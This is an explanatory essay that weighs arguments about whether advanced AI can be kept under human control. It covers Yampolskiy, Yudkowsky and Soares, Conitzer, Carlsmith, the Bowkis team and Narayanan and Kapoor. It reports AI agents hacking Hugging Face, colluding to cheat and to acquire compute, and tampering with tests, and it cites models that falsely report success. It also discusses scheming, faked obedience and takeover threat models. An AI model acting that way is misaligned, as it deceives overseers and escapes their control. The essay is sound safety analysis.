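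AI agents add another difficulty. They call a model repeatedly and act on the results, so an agent may run forever even if every call finishes. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps, or give the system a growing penalty for continuing, so that it always stops. They stress that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. For example, an agent limited to a thousand steps could still delete a company's files in the first ten.

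Alignment is also harder to ensure than halting when a system is built from parts. A finite sequence of steps that each halt will also halt, but harmless parts can make a harmful whole. Großmann cites research in which people could piece together harmful information from answers that were each safe. A trained network is built from additions and multiplications, which are neither aligned nor misaligned, so it cannot inherit alignment from them.

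For today's networks, the main mathematical obstacle is the amount of work that verification would take. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to be fast on large cases. Verifying a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models, can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. These results describe the worst case, and Großmann concedes that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. One research programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, aims to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce numerical guarantees, which would be only as good as the specification and the model.

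### Whether the less intelligent can control the more intelligent

Yampolskiy also argues, without relying on computability theory, that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Anything that controlled a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so it would need a controller too, and so on without end. He adds that nobody could predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent.

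*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* reaches a similar conclusion from theorems by Gödel and Turing, arguing that any sufficiently powerful AI model will be unpredictable. But people can put limits on things they can't predict. A casino doesn't know where the roulette ball will land, but it knows the ball will land in one of the pockets, and it knows the most it could lose.

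A less intelligent controller can also control a system if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Many people can check a finished sudoku they couldn't have solved. How much this helps depends on the task. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy contrasted a flight-booking program with an AI that invents new physics. A tester can check the booking program for known mistakes, such as a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive, but nobody has a list of the ways new physics might be dangerous.

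Because nobody has observed a superintelligence, both sides rely on analogies. Yampolskiy quotes the remark that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Tigers, however, didn't design humans or get to test them first. He also quotes two researchers, Everitt and Hutter, who see design as humanity's key advantage because an AI's designers decide its goals, and greater intelligence isn't a threat in a system that only tries to help. But training may not produce the goal that developers intended, as with the agent that ignored the coin.

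Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has called a baby and its mother the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and said that developers should make AI care about people as a mother does (Fortune, 2025). Yampolskiy had used the same example five years earlier to argue the opposite, since babies are well looked after but not in charge. If control means being able to direct, correct and stop someone, Yampolskiy is right. A baby can get its mother out of bed but can't stop her from having it vaccinated. Hinton's example shows alignment rather than control, and it relies on instincts that took millions of years to evolve and sometimes fail.

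Adults, though, often control people who know far more than they do. Shareholders dismiss chief executives, and patients sue surgeons. Yampolskiy replied on The Great Simplification that a group can always control an individual because all humans have roughly the same intelligence and power, and that this would not hold for something "a million times smarter". This is a strong objection to relying on courts and company boards alone. But even among humans, power doesn't come only from intelligence. A brilliant prisoner stays in prison because the guards have the keys. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI that already has internet access, because it starts with some of the means to escape control.

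The perpetual motion analogy is weaker. A perpetual motion machine would break the law of conservation of energy, which physicists have tested extensively, but no known law forbids a very intelligent system that accepts correction. The analogy depends on Yampolskiy's claim that control would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable it becomes and whoever attacks it. Probably no machine could meet that standard, but people might not need one that does.

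### Whether "safer" is safe enough

Yampolskiy accepts that safety work helps, writing that people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts". But he argues that partial safety isn't enough when the possible outcome is extinction, because even small risks add up.

The arithmetic supports his argument if the risk stays constant. At the earlier illustrative figure of 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, and over a long enough period it falls to almost nothing. Cutting the risk to a constant 0.1% a year makes that decline take about ten times as long, but the chance still falls to almost nothing.

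The result changes if the risk keeps falling. If the yearly chance of disaster starts at 1% and falls smoothly by half every ten years, each year's risk is about 7% smaller than the last, and the yearly risks add up to only about 15% over all future years. The chance of never having a disaster is then about 86%. If the risk instead halved in a single step at the end of each decade, that chance would be about 82%.

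| Illustrative yearly chance of disaster | No disaster in 10 years | No disaster in 100 years | No disaster ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% every year | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 93% | 86% | 86% |

Every year in the last row carries some risk, yet disaster is far from certain. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky writes that an impossibility proof would have to rule out an AI that keeps its goals through many rounds of self-modification with "bounded low cumulative failure probability". The proof would have to show that the total risk can't stay small, not just that the risk is never zero.

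Even a disaster that is certain to happen eventually may not matter in practice. If the chance of disaster were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, disaster would be certain in the end. But the chance of having avoided it would stay above 50% for more than 10^29 years, and the universe is only about 10^10 years old.

None of this shows that the real risk will fall. If more capable AI made the risk double every ten years, starting from the same 1%, the chance of getting through fifty years would be about 1%. Großmann warns that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and that competition could favour AI systems that behave worse. At one failure per million uses, a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. People can learn from failures they recover from and make later ones rarer, but they can't do this after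 a permanent failure.

On the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said that safety measures buy time. He also said that governments should permanently ban general superintelligence but let companies build narrow tools, such as a model that only predicts how proteins fold. In 2020 he asked for more people and money for safety research, and wrote that his results should not be an excuse for the field to give up.

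## The argument that present methods will not work in time

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Soares is its president, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

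Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is about as bleak as Yampolskiy's, but they don't share his view that no method could ever work. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that they do not think alignment is impossible. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on their book's website, they write that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a MIRI statement that both men helped write, expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Better methods would change the forecast, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone will find them in time. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard", as Kraus (2025) recalls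 in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

### The premises

The argument has four main premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them. They do not design them part by part, so nobody specifies what a system wants.
2. Good behaviour in training does not fix what a system will want once it is far more capable.
3. People cannot correct a failure with superintelligence afterwards, because the system would stop them.
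4. Companies and countries are competing, so they won't wait for a solution.

Hardly anyone disputes the description of training. The book's website compares the field to alchemy, which had recipes that sometimes worked but no theory to explain why.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of birth control to explain why an AI's good behaviour might not last. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, and sexual desire helped to produce them. Then humans invented contraception, which let them satisfy the desire without having children. Nobody watching people 10,000 years ago could have predicted this, because the option did not exist yet. Similarly, a model that developers reward for helpful answers might end up wanting something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training. The difference might not show until the model had new options.

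An AI with the wrong aims could be deadly even if it bore people no ill will. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, explains that power is useful for almost any long-term goal. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems would benefit from more computers and electricity, and people would compete with it for electricity and could switch it off. This argument assumes that a superintelligence would pursue long-term goals. Bensinger and colleagues consider that very likely, but a system that answered one question and then stopped would have much less use for power.

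Yudkowsky compares the lack of a second chance to losing a space probe. In 1982 a faulty command made the Viking 1 lander on Mars lose its radio link with Earth. Engineers could easily have fixed the mistake if the lander had still been able to receive commands. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would be worse, because it would have a reason to cut the link itself.

The flat prediction in the book's title is justified only if every premise is close to certain. Suppose someone accepts the premise about training and gives each of the other three an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The whole argument then has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of holding. Critics complain that the book sets out to prove that current techniques must fail but shows only that they might. In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds premises in it "that aren't fully explained". But even a 25% chance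 that the argument holds would be an extraordinary risk to take with everyone's lives.

### The book's first year

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) looked back in September at events since the book's publication. They write that by March, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack about as well as a nation-state. OpenAI's agents had begun to break loose in May, about two months before the hacking that made the news. The agents had also worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire computing resources. An investigation in August showed that the episode was worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied.

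The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer agrees that the danger to cybersecurity is now undeniable, but adds in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that people still disagree about how much to blame the AI and how much to blame the people who instructed it and chose its surroundings. An agent that breaks out of a test to get a better score has clearly done something its developers didn't want. That fits what Yudkowsky and Soares say about training, but it doesn't show that the agent has lasting aims of its own. People discovered these failures, investigated them and could change the systems afterwards, which is how critics of the book expect safety to improve.

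The evidence on speed is more favourable to the book. Almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress over the previous 18 months, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were furthest off. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

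Progress has still been slower than in the best-known fast scenario, *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025. Two members of the group, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%.

### How self-improving AI would shorten the time

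Recursive self-improvement could greatly shorten the time left for safety work. Suppose that at today's pace, superintelligence is five years away and a reliable way to align it is ten years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, superintelligence arrives in six months and the alignment method in a year, which is still too late. For alignment to come first, AI would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as it speeds up research toward superintelligence.

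Some kinds of preparation can't speed up much. Conitzer quotes an Anthropic post on self-improvement, which says more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". The post uses such bottlenecks to explain why daily life would change less abruptly than the laboratory. But they would also slow legislators, courts and treaty negotiators, who would have to oversee a laboratory that was not slowing down.

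Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the AI Futures Project now expects an AI to match the research staff of an AI company sometime in 2027. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, tried a small version of AI building AI by asking an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The resulting model was poor, so the trial mainly shows that AI can carry out the steps of building a model without help, not that it can design a successor better than itself.

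Conitzer worries most that experts don't agree on what they are preparing for. In October 2026, at an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person dropped out because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing software security holes to making sure an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

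Conitzer thinks the members were imagining very different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems but mostly stays inside computers. Others pictured AI that runs robot factories while still reasoning in ways people can follow. A more extreme possibility is AI that thinks in concepts no human can grasp. Conitzer compares people in that position to a dog whose owner is choosing between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey. The dog can show what it wants for dinner but can't give useful advice about the move. Better cybersecurity would help with the mildest of these outcomes but do little about the most extreme.

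Many safety-minded people at AI companies propose having AI do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes some such help but calls full automation close to a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be the last piece of alignment work that people do. If they got it wrong, they would hand the remaining work to a misaligned system. Keeping people involved may not solve this, because they may defer to the AI. Conitzer doubts that a judge would often overrule an opaque "high-risk" label for a defendant, and a superhuman AI could be much more persuasive than a label.

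### Whether good behaviour will carry over

Some critics think Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about what training produces. The researcher Quintin Pope argues that AI systems learn mostly from human writing, so they are likely to resemble humans more than a random mind would. Today's models usually understand what a request means and act on it, although Yudkowsky once expected even simple goals to be very hard to instil.

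*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* interprets the birth-control example differently. People use contraception, but most still want children, so evolution's "training" partly worked. The essay also describes a plan in which developers build AI agents that follow instructions, tell them to prevent an AI takeover, and give them wide freedom to do it. For the plan to work, the agents must keep following instructions when they have far more power than they had in training, enough that they could take over, and the essay calls this only "plausible".

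Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the book's website that an AI could behave well 95% of the time today for many reasons that would not lead to a good future. It might be well-meaning, or it might be too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. The two systems would look alike until one had the chance to seize power. Better behaviour in ordinary use is therefore some evidence of good aims, but weaker evidence than it seems. Tests that offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave are more informative, as long as the model doesn't realise it is being tested.

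### Whether smaller failures will teach enough

Many alignment researchers expect to learn from failures before one becomes fatal. Paul Christiano objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must get alignment right on the first try that matters with the claim that they can't learn anything from earlier tries. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second, because researchers can experiment on weaker systems and discard methods that fail. Others have added that an AI will probably try to deceive people before it is good at deception, which would give researchers a chance to catch it and study what went wrong.

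Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments teach something but doubt that the lessons will be enough. In their view, an AI weak enough to study safely will always differ in many important ways from the first one powerful enough to take over, and researchers would have to foresee those differences. They also say their argument doesn't require fast progress. Their book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which causes a catastrophe although it is not far beyond human level. Critics answer that the story still depends on a sudden jump, because Sable gains the ability and the desire to escape almost overnight.

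The disagreement is about how well safety methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next. The case for learning step by step would be stronger if a method that removed deception from one model also worked on its successors. If researchers had to invent a new fix every time, Yudkowsky and Soares would look right, since nobody can test the fix for the final generation in advance.

An effort that gets only one try can still succeed. Viking 1 was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked. But its designers understood the physics of landing and could test the parachute and engines separately on Earth. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a neural network's aims change as it becomes more capable. If developers could read a model's aims directly from its internal workings, they could catch a dangerous system before it acted and then try again.

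### Whether competition rules out waiting

People often describe the race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Conitzer shows that whether this description fits depends on the size and kind of risk. In his simple model, two players each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r* to both players.

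If the risks add up, two projects cause damage of 2*r*. With *r* at 3/4, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each ends up with 1 − 2 × 3/4 = −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if both waited. With *r* at 3/2, racing hurts even the player who does it, so a selfish player who understood the risk would stop.

Conitzer also considers the possibility that either every such project ends in disaster or none does, in which case a second project adds no risk.

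| Expected damage *r* | If the risks add up | If two projects are no riskier than one |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both race and both gain | Both race and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both race and both lose | Both race and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither races | Stable if both race, and also if neither does |

In the bottom right case, each side races only because it expects the other to. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle alone, but if one will anyway, the other may as well enjoy candles too. The neighbours could agree to stop, and once each trusted the other to comply, neither would have a reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties.

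Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right that companies are racing now but wrong that they will keep racing. If leaders came to believe the risk was as high as the book says, the incentives in Conitzer's model would change. But real players disagree about *r*. A company that puts it at 1/4 will race even if everyone else puts it at 3/2, and then the others may join in.

### Estimates from inside the field

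Some leading researchers share the worry about time but not the near-certainty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Human Compatible* that researchers were only starting to understand how to analyse the simplest real decision-making systems, "let alone machines intelligent enough to design their own successors". Conitzer, who quotes the passage, isn't sure that researchers understand those simpler systems much better in 2026.

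Evan Hubinger, who was leading alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% just after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned. In a post that Wennerberg quotes, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said current risks are low, and that he was describing the danger without proper safeguards.

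Soares is far more pessimistic. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left, and he has stopped saving for retirement, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks humanity will probably survive and may hope to improve the odds by doing safety work inside a company, while someone with Soares's estimate has more reason to want the companies to stop.

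Other estimates cover much shorter periods. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would make normal life impossible for readers of his post. His estimate included death and enslavement but also collateral damage such as wars, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's. Christiano objects to Yudkowsky's argument but now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. He has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). People can therefore reject the claim that safety work is bound to fail and still conclude that it needs more time.

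### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

If safety work lacks time, the natural remedy is to delay superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed postponing it until 2040. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act, so the plan would delay it by ten years.

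The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, starts with a deal between the major powers, including a slowdown that the United States and China can verify. Companies would publish their AI research, and dozens of them around the world would catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios for *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so outsiders could check their safety work. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants the final stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

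Openness would make secret racing harder and let more researchers look for mistakes. It would also bring many more companies close to superintelligence, so inspectors would have more places to watch, and anyone who broke the deal would start from a stronger position. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that the group still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and wants people to work out rival plans in as much detail as this one.

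The value of ten extra years also depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. If Christiano was right in 2022, they could use the time to test and discard many methods. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even after long experimentation on weak AI, stronger AI would differ in too many ways to foresee. On their view, a delay would help only if researchers used it to move from following recipes to really understanding what they were building.

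The political obstacles, according to Axios, include a gridlocked Congress, global competition, tensions with China, and a Trump administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

By December the dispute had shifted to how long a slowdown should last and who must join it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, read Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that much would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so other countries would probably have to slow down too. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China were determined to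 race regardless, he would restart development, but only as fast as the United States needed to stay ahead.

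## The case that control is a solvable problem of engineering and policy

Many people who build AI accept much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about training but still expect humans to stay in control. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who once co-led similar work at OpenAI, has written that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

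Even if control is a solvable problem, it may be far from solved. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both.

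The engineering case rests on four claims: builders choose the system they will have to control, several imperfect safeguards can together cut the risk, people can test and correct their methods with each generation of models, and AI can do part of the safety research.

### Builders choose what they have to control

Amodei thinks the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully a company trains it, how well researchers can see its internal workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster.

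Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, described in a September 2025 talk what it would take for an AI to try to seize power (Carlsmith, 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*). The AI would have to make and follow plans. It would have to care about results in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. He points out that someone who wants a coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to run for president first. The AI's situation would also have to make the attempt worthwhile. Employers, for example, rely on security checks and the threat of prison as well as good character to prevent embezzlement by office workers.

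A builder can work on all of these conditions and also choose the order of events. Carlsmith thinks it is safer to make a system more capable while it still has no chance to do great harm, study it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. Introducing an unfamiliar system and giving it power at the same time is dangerous.

Customers, however, want agents that can carry out long projects, and Carlsmith finds it "worryingly plausible" that ordinary commercial pressure will produce systems that plan and care about long-term results. Builders can choose safer designs, but the safest may sell worst. Security checks and penalties also deter a system less as it gets better at evading them.

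### Several imperfect safeguards

Engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A car has brakes, seat belts and airbags, and none of them has to be perfect. AI companies similarly train models to behave well, test them before release, monitor what they do and restrict what they may access.

Suppose an AI system would cause 10,000 dangerous failures if nothing stopped it, and a company has three safeguards that each miss 10% of them. If the safeguards fail independently, the first misses 1,000 failures, the second misses 100 of those, and the third misses 10 of those, or 0.1% of the original total. But if all three miss the same failures, 1,000 get through, as many as with one safeguard.

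Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss greatly increases the share of failures that get past all of them. Suppose 1% of failures are of a kind that no safeguard can detect, and the safeguards are independent for the rest. Each one still misses 10% overall, so it looks as good as before when measured on its own.

| How the safeguards fail | Failures that get past three, out of 10,000 | Failures that get past four |
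|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 1 |
| Independently, except for a shared blind spot of 1% | about 107 | about 101 |
| On exactly the same cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the shared blind spot, three safeguards let through more than ten times as many failures as they would if their misses were independent. Adding a fourth hardly helps, so the company would do better to find out what its safeguards have in common.

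People disagree about how independent of one another AI safeguards can be. Two safeguards may use models trained on the same data, or reflect the same mistaken idea about how AI systems misbehave. An AI that hides its aims could also make several safeguards fail together. Carlsmith notes that a nuclear plant may be hard to make safe, but it isn't trying to be unsafe. A capable AI system trying to get past its safeguards would look for cases they all miss.

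The overlap is also hard to measure, because nobody has a list of the failures that every safeguard missed. Developers can plant known problems and count how many each safeguard catches, but this covers only problems that somebody has thought of. They can make independence more likely by combining very different safeguards, such as tests of behaviour, study of a model's internal workings and inspection by people outside the company. Multiplying the three miss rates to get 0.1% assumes complete independence, which needs separate evidence.

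### Carlsmith's four steps

*Giving AIs safe motivations*, the August 2025 essay behind Carlsmith's talk, describes in more detail how people could come to trust a very powerful AI. It deals with situations in which an AI could take over and people are relying on it not to try, which Carlsmith calls "dangerous inputs". He calls situations in which the AI could not take over "safe inputs". Developers can train and test an AI only on safe inputs, because they could not undo a takeover and try again.

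People sometimes get things right on the first try, as NASA did with Viking 1. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, although Bob has never had the chance to do so. An AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one that people could imagine, which is a much lower standard than the perfection Yampolskiy demands.

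Carlsmith divides the work into four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions in the safe situations that people can test.
2. Make sure it isn't faking, meaning that it doesn't behave well just to mislead people about what it will do later.
3. Learn enough about how AI behaviour carries over to new situations to be justifiably confident that the AI will also follow instructions in the dangerous ones.
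4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

Getting an AI to follow instructions depends on people being able to tell whether it followed them. A coding model might tamper with the test that checks its program, and if nobody notices, training will reward it for cheating. The problem grows as AI takes on work that people can't judge. Carlsmith asks whether a giant team of average gig workers could evaluate research in string theory. People might be able to check a stronger AI with a slightly weaker one they already trust, if they give it more time or run many copies of it. Nobody knows how much weaker the checking AI can be before this stops working.

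Carlsmith thinks ruling out faking is probably the hardest step. A good enough faker behaves exactly like a trustworthy system, so watching its behaviour is not enough. Researchers can train a model to deceive in a known way and study it, or look for deception that arises by itself. They can also try to examine the reasoning behind a model's behaviour. Many current models produce written reasoning, which Carlsmith compares to a corporation's internal memos. Like memos, it is useful to an outsider only if it gives the real reasons for a decision, and sometimes it doesn't.

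Other researchers examine the network itself. Anthropic found a pattern inside one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model connected almost any subject to the bridge. Such control over a single concept is impressive, but it is far from a complete account of a model's goals. Carlsmith also warns that a superhuman system may use concepts people can't understand.

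If the AI isn't faking, Carlsmith thinks the remaining uncertainty about how it will behave in new situations becomes a difficult but ordinary scientific problem. Unlike psychologists studying people, researchers can put the same AI through a huge number of situations, change one detail of its training, and run everything again at computer speed. He imagines researchers pressing a button after every change to see how the model behaves across all of these situations. With enough of this work, he suggests, people might come to trust an AI of roughly human ability with the option to take over the world more than they would trust a human with it, though he doesn't think either should have that option.

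The last step looks comparatively easy to Carlsmith, because sabotage, violence and attempted takeovers would flagrantly break almost any sensible instructions.

Carlsmith's account is useful partly because it shows which failures people would notice. If an AI keeps disobeying in tests that people can judge, its developers can see that they have failed and hold it back, but if it is faking obedience, they may believe they have succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept his whole list of steps and still expect researchers to fail at the second or third. Carlsmith doesn't call the list a solution and isn't sure it "even warrants the term 'plan'".

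### Correcting each generation

Christiano's argument that researchers can learn from failures in weaker systems also supports the engineering case. For example, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development, according to Axios.

Carlsmith adds that handling the first dangerous situation successfully would be evidence that the approach works. The AI system made safe this way could then help with its successors. But each more powerful generation would bring new dangerous situations, and developers would have to handle those correctly without practicing first, too.

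This method depends on failures that people notice and survive. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the intention appears in the model's written reasoning or the action is obviously deceptive. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they warn that methods tested on these models may not work on much stronger ones.

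### Having AI do the safety research

Carlsmith expects AI to speed up much of this science. He thinks studying a model's internal workings is especially well suited to automation because experiments give quick and fairly clear results. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". If AI can do years of safety research in months, the shortage of time that worries Conitzer and Christiano might be less severe.

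Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a common version of the plan. People first confirm that one generation of AI agents isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Those agents then help gather evidence about the next generation, which helps with the one after that, and people hand over more of the work each time. At every stage, somebody has to combine the evidence into an estimate of how likely the new agents are to be scheming.

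Bowkis and colleagues argue that the research could look convincing and be catastrophically wrong even if every agent is honest and none sabotages the work. They distinguish tasks that people can check, such as a mathematical proof, from tasks where human judgement is systematically unreliable. Alignment research includes many tasks of the second kind. For example, researchers can measure whether a model answers honestly in a test, but they have to use judgement to infer from the result how a much more capable model would behave in a situation nobody has tried.

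Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to give up the idea. That error caused no disaster, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe, they may not discover the mistake until after they release it.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI could make this worse. Developers train research agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. They can produce far more research than people have time to check, and copies of one model are likely to make the same errors.

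That last point is the problem of overlapping safeguards again. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each offering evidence that the next generation isn't scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but it is much higher if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave. Even then, a reader could check each paper and find nothing wrong.

Current models already give some cause for concern. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Bowkis and colleagues take these figures from the companies' own reports in spring 2026. Many such errors are easy to catch now, but that may change as the work gets harder to check.

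Bowkis and colleagues show how automated research could mislead people, but not how likely that is. Their objection applies most strongly to plans that hand over judgements about safety to AI, and much less to using AI to write code or run experiments that people can verify. They also propose ways to make progress, such as giving agents the records of a finished research project whose outcome they don't know and seeing whether they reach the right conclusions. Another is to train agents on related tasks that people can check, although someone would still have to show that the skill carries over. They report "minimal progress" on that problem so far, citing Leike, the researcher who thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

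### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, for reasons that have little to do with alignment research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades.

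Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they describe as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but can do vastly more because they have better technology. Similarly, an AI could be brilliant and still have little power if nobody gave it money, equipment or authority. Narayanan and Kapoor find it implausible that an organisation would put an AI in charge of something important before it had proved reliable in less important work. An AI that misread simple instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would probably have failed at smaller jobs first.

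Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for productivity, because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and work to benefit from electric motors. People have extra reason for caution in dangerous settings. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Slow adoption gives courts, regulators, insurers and professional bodies time to respond. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, much as operating machines replaced a great deal of manual labour.

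They therefore want governments to make society more resilient, so that no single failure does too much harm, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies. They argue that such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

Critics can object that an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for factories and hospitals to adopt it. Recursive self-improvement could therefore happen inside a few companies while the rest of the economy had barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that laboratories can advance much faster than society adopts the results, so rapid progress in the past 18 months doesn't refute them. But the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe could arise before adoption began.

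The events of summer 2026 are a more direct challenge. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorization. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. An agent that could do all this would be turning intelligence into power without anyone giving it authority. Supporters of Narayanan and Kapoor's view could answer that the break-in was a security failure, and that companies respond to such failures by improving security. This is a reasonable reading of one incident, but it would be less convincing if such incidents kept getting worse.

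Power can also shift without one decisive event. Carlsmith observes that humans now hold most of the power, though no individual human took over the world and humans never jointly agreed to dominate chimpanzees. His point was that a large population of AI systems could push people aside even if no single system was strong enough to do it. When a listener objected that humans had never staged an uprising against the chimpanzees, he agreed that the comparison had many limits.

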